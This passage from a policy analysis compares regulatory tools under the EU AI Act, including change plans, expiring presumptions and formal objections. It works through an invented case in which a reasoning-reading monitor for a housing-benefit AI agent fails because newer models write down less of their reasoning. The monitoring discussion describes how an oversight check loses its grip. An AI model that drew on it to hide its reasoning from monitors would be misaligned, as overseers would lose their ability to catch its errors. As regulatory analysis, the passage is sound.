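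Common specifications work better for filling a gap than for correcting a flawed standard. If the Commission has already cited a standard on monitoring, it would have to withdraw or restrict that citation before it could replace the standard with a common specification. It would also need technical experts to write the text, and the member states could block it. The Commission has used common specifications before. In July 2022 it adopted them for high-risk blood tests, including those for HIV and SARS-CoV-2, and gave makers two years to switch.

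An expiry date takes effect whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. FIPS 140 certificates normally last five years, and on 21 September 2026 the US programme moved every module validated under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to a "historical" list. Agencies may keep these modules in existing systems if they accept the risk, but should not buy them for new ones.

Many replacement modules were still awaiting validation. In July 2026, FedRAMP counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing. It advised cloud providers whose new module was still in the queue either to start using it before NIST had validated it or to keep using the old one, and to record the choice as a risk in both cases. Expiry forced everyone to move at once, even if nothing was wrong with their module, and NIST could not process the applications in time.

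The AI Act limits certificates from notified bodies to four years for the listed sensitive uses and five for regulated products. Providers that assess themselves have no certificate to renew. The Act sets no expiry date for harmonised standards, so a citation stays in force until the Commission changes it.

American aviation has offered pilots some protection from penalties in exchange for incident data since 1976. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and removes names before anyone analyses the reports. NASA has received more than two million reports.

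Reports can show an authority sooner that a practice has stopped working, but the authority must still use one of the other procedures to change the standard. For AI monitoring, the most useful data would be the share of planted errors that each firm's monitor catches, because a falling share shows a problem before anybody is hurt. A firm that must report this share to keep its presumption must also keep running the test.

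### One unreliable monitor under three tools

In this invented example, the Commission cites a standard for monitoring AI agents on 1 January 2028. The standard requires a second model to read the agent's written reasoning. Twelve providers adopt it and gain a presumption. One of them sells an agent that several cities use to assess 1,000 housing benefit applications a week in total. The agent makes a serious error in 20 of these. When the standard takes effect, the monitor catches 17 of the 20.

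On 1 July 2028 a government laboratory finds that the method has become unreliable because the newest models write down less of their reasoning. The monitor now catches six of the 20 errors made each week, so 14 get through, 11 more than before. The table assumes that the provider does nothing until the tool allows or forces it to act.

| Tool | When practice changes | Extra errors that reach applicants |
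|---|---|---|
| Change plan approved in advance | After 3 weeks | 33 |
| Presumption that expires after two years | 1 January 2030, after 78 weeks | 858 |
| Formal objection, if it takes two years | Mid-2030, after 104 weeks | 1,144 |

In the change plan in its first conformity assessment, the provider declared that it would replace the monitor if the catch rate fell below 70%, and described how it would test the new one. The provider therefore needs no new assessment. If it hosts the agent, it can switch every city to the new monitor on the same day. A city that runs its own copy has to install the update, and might not do so.

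But the new monitor does not use the method in the cited standard, so the provider loses the presumption for that requirement and has to prove that its monitoring is adequate. A firm that counts its costs as in the earlier model may prefer to keep the old monitor running to preserve its legal protection. The plan avoids the delay of a new assessment, but the firm still has this reason to wait. The plan works well only if the standard covers any monitor above a certain catch rate, or if the provider loses its protection when it ignores its own plan.

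With a fixed expiry date, the presumption lasts 18 months after the laboratory's discovery and then ends for all twelve providers. If the standards committee starts on a replacement at once, it would have about six months to write the draft. EN 18286 took 349 days from enquiry to citation, so at the same speed the new draft would have to enter enquiry by mid-January 2029. If the replacement is late, providers with good monitors lose the presumption along with those whose monitors have failed. The cities can keep using the agent either way, because expiry removes the presumption but does not take the product off the market.

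A member state starts a formal objection. While the Commission considers it, the presumption continues, even for providers that put new systems on the market after the discovery. An authority can still use the laboratory's results to rebut the presumption for the housing agent, which might take only a few months. But it would have to do the same for each of the other eleven providers, and authorities in different countries might disagree. Once the Commission withdraws the citation, new systems no longer get the presumption, but an agent that a city already uses stays in service unless an authority finds that it presents a risk or breaks the law. If the objection took five years, as it did for the gates, there would be about 2,860 extra errors.

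All three counts begin on the day the laboratory reported its finding, but the monitor may have been failing before then. If the presumption had required the twelve providers to report their catch rates every month, the authority might have noticed the fall in April, when several providers moved to a new model. A warning thirteen weeks earlier would have spared 143 applicants an error under either the change plan or the formal objection, if somebody had been reading the figures. It would have made no difference under the expiry date, which was fixed in advance.
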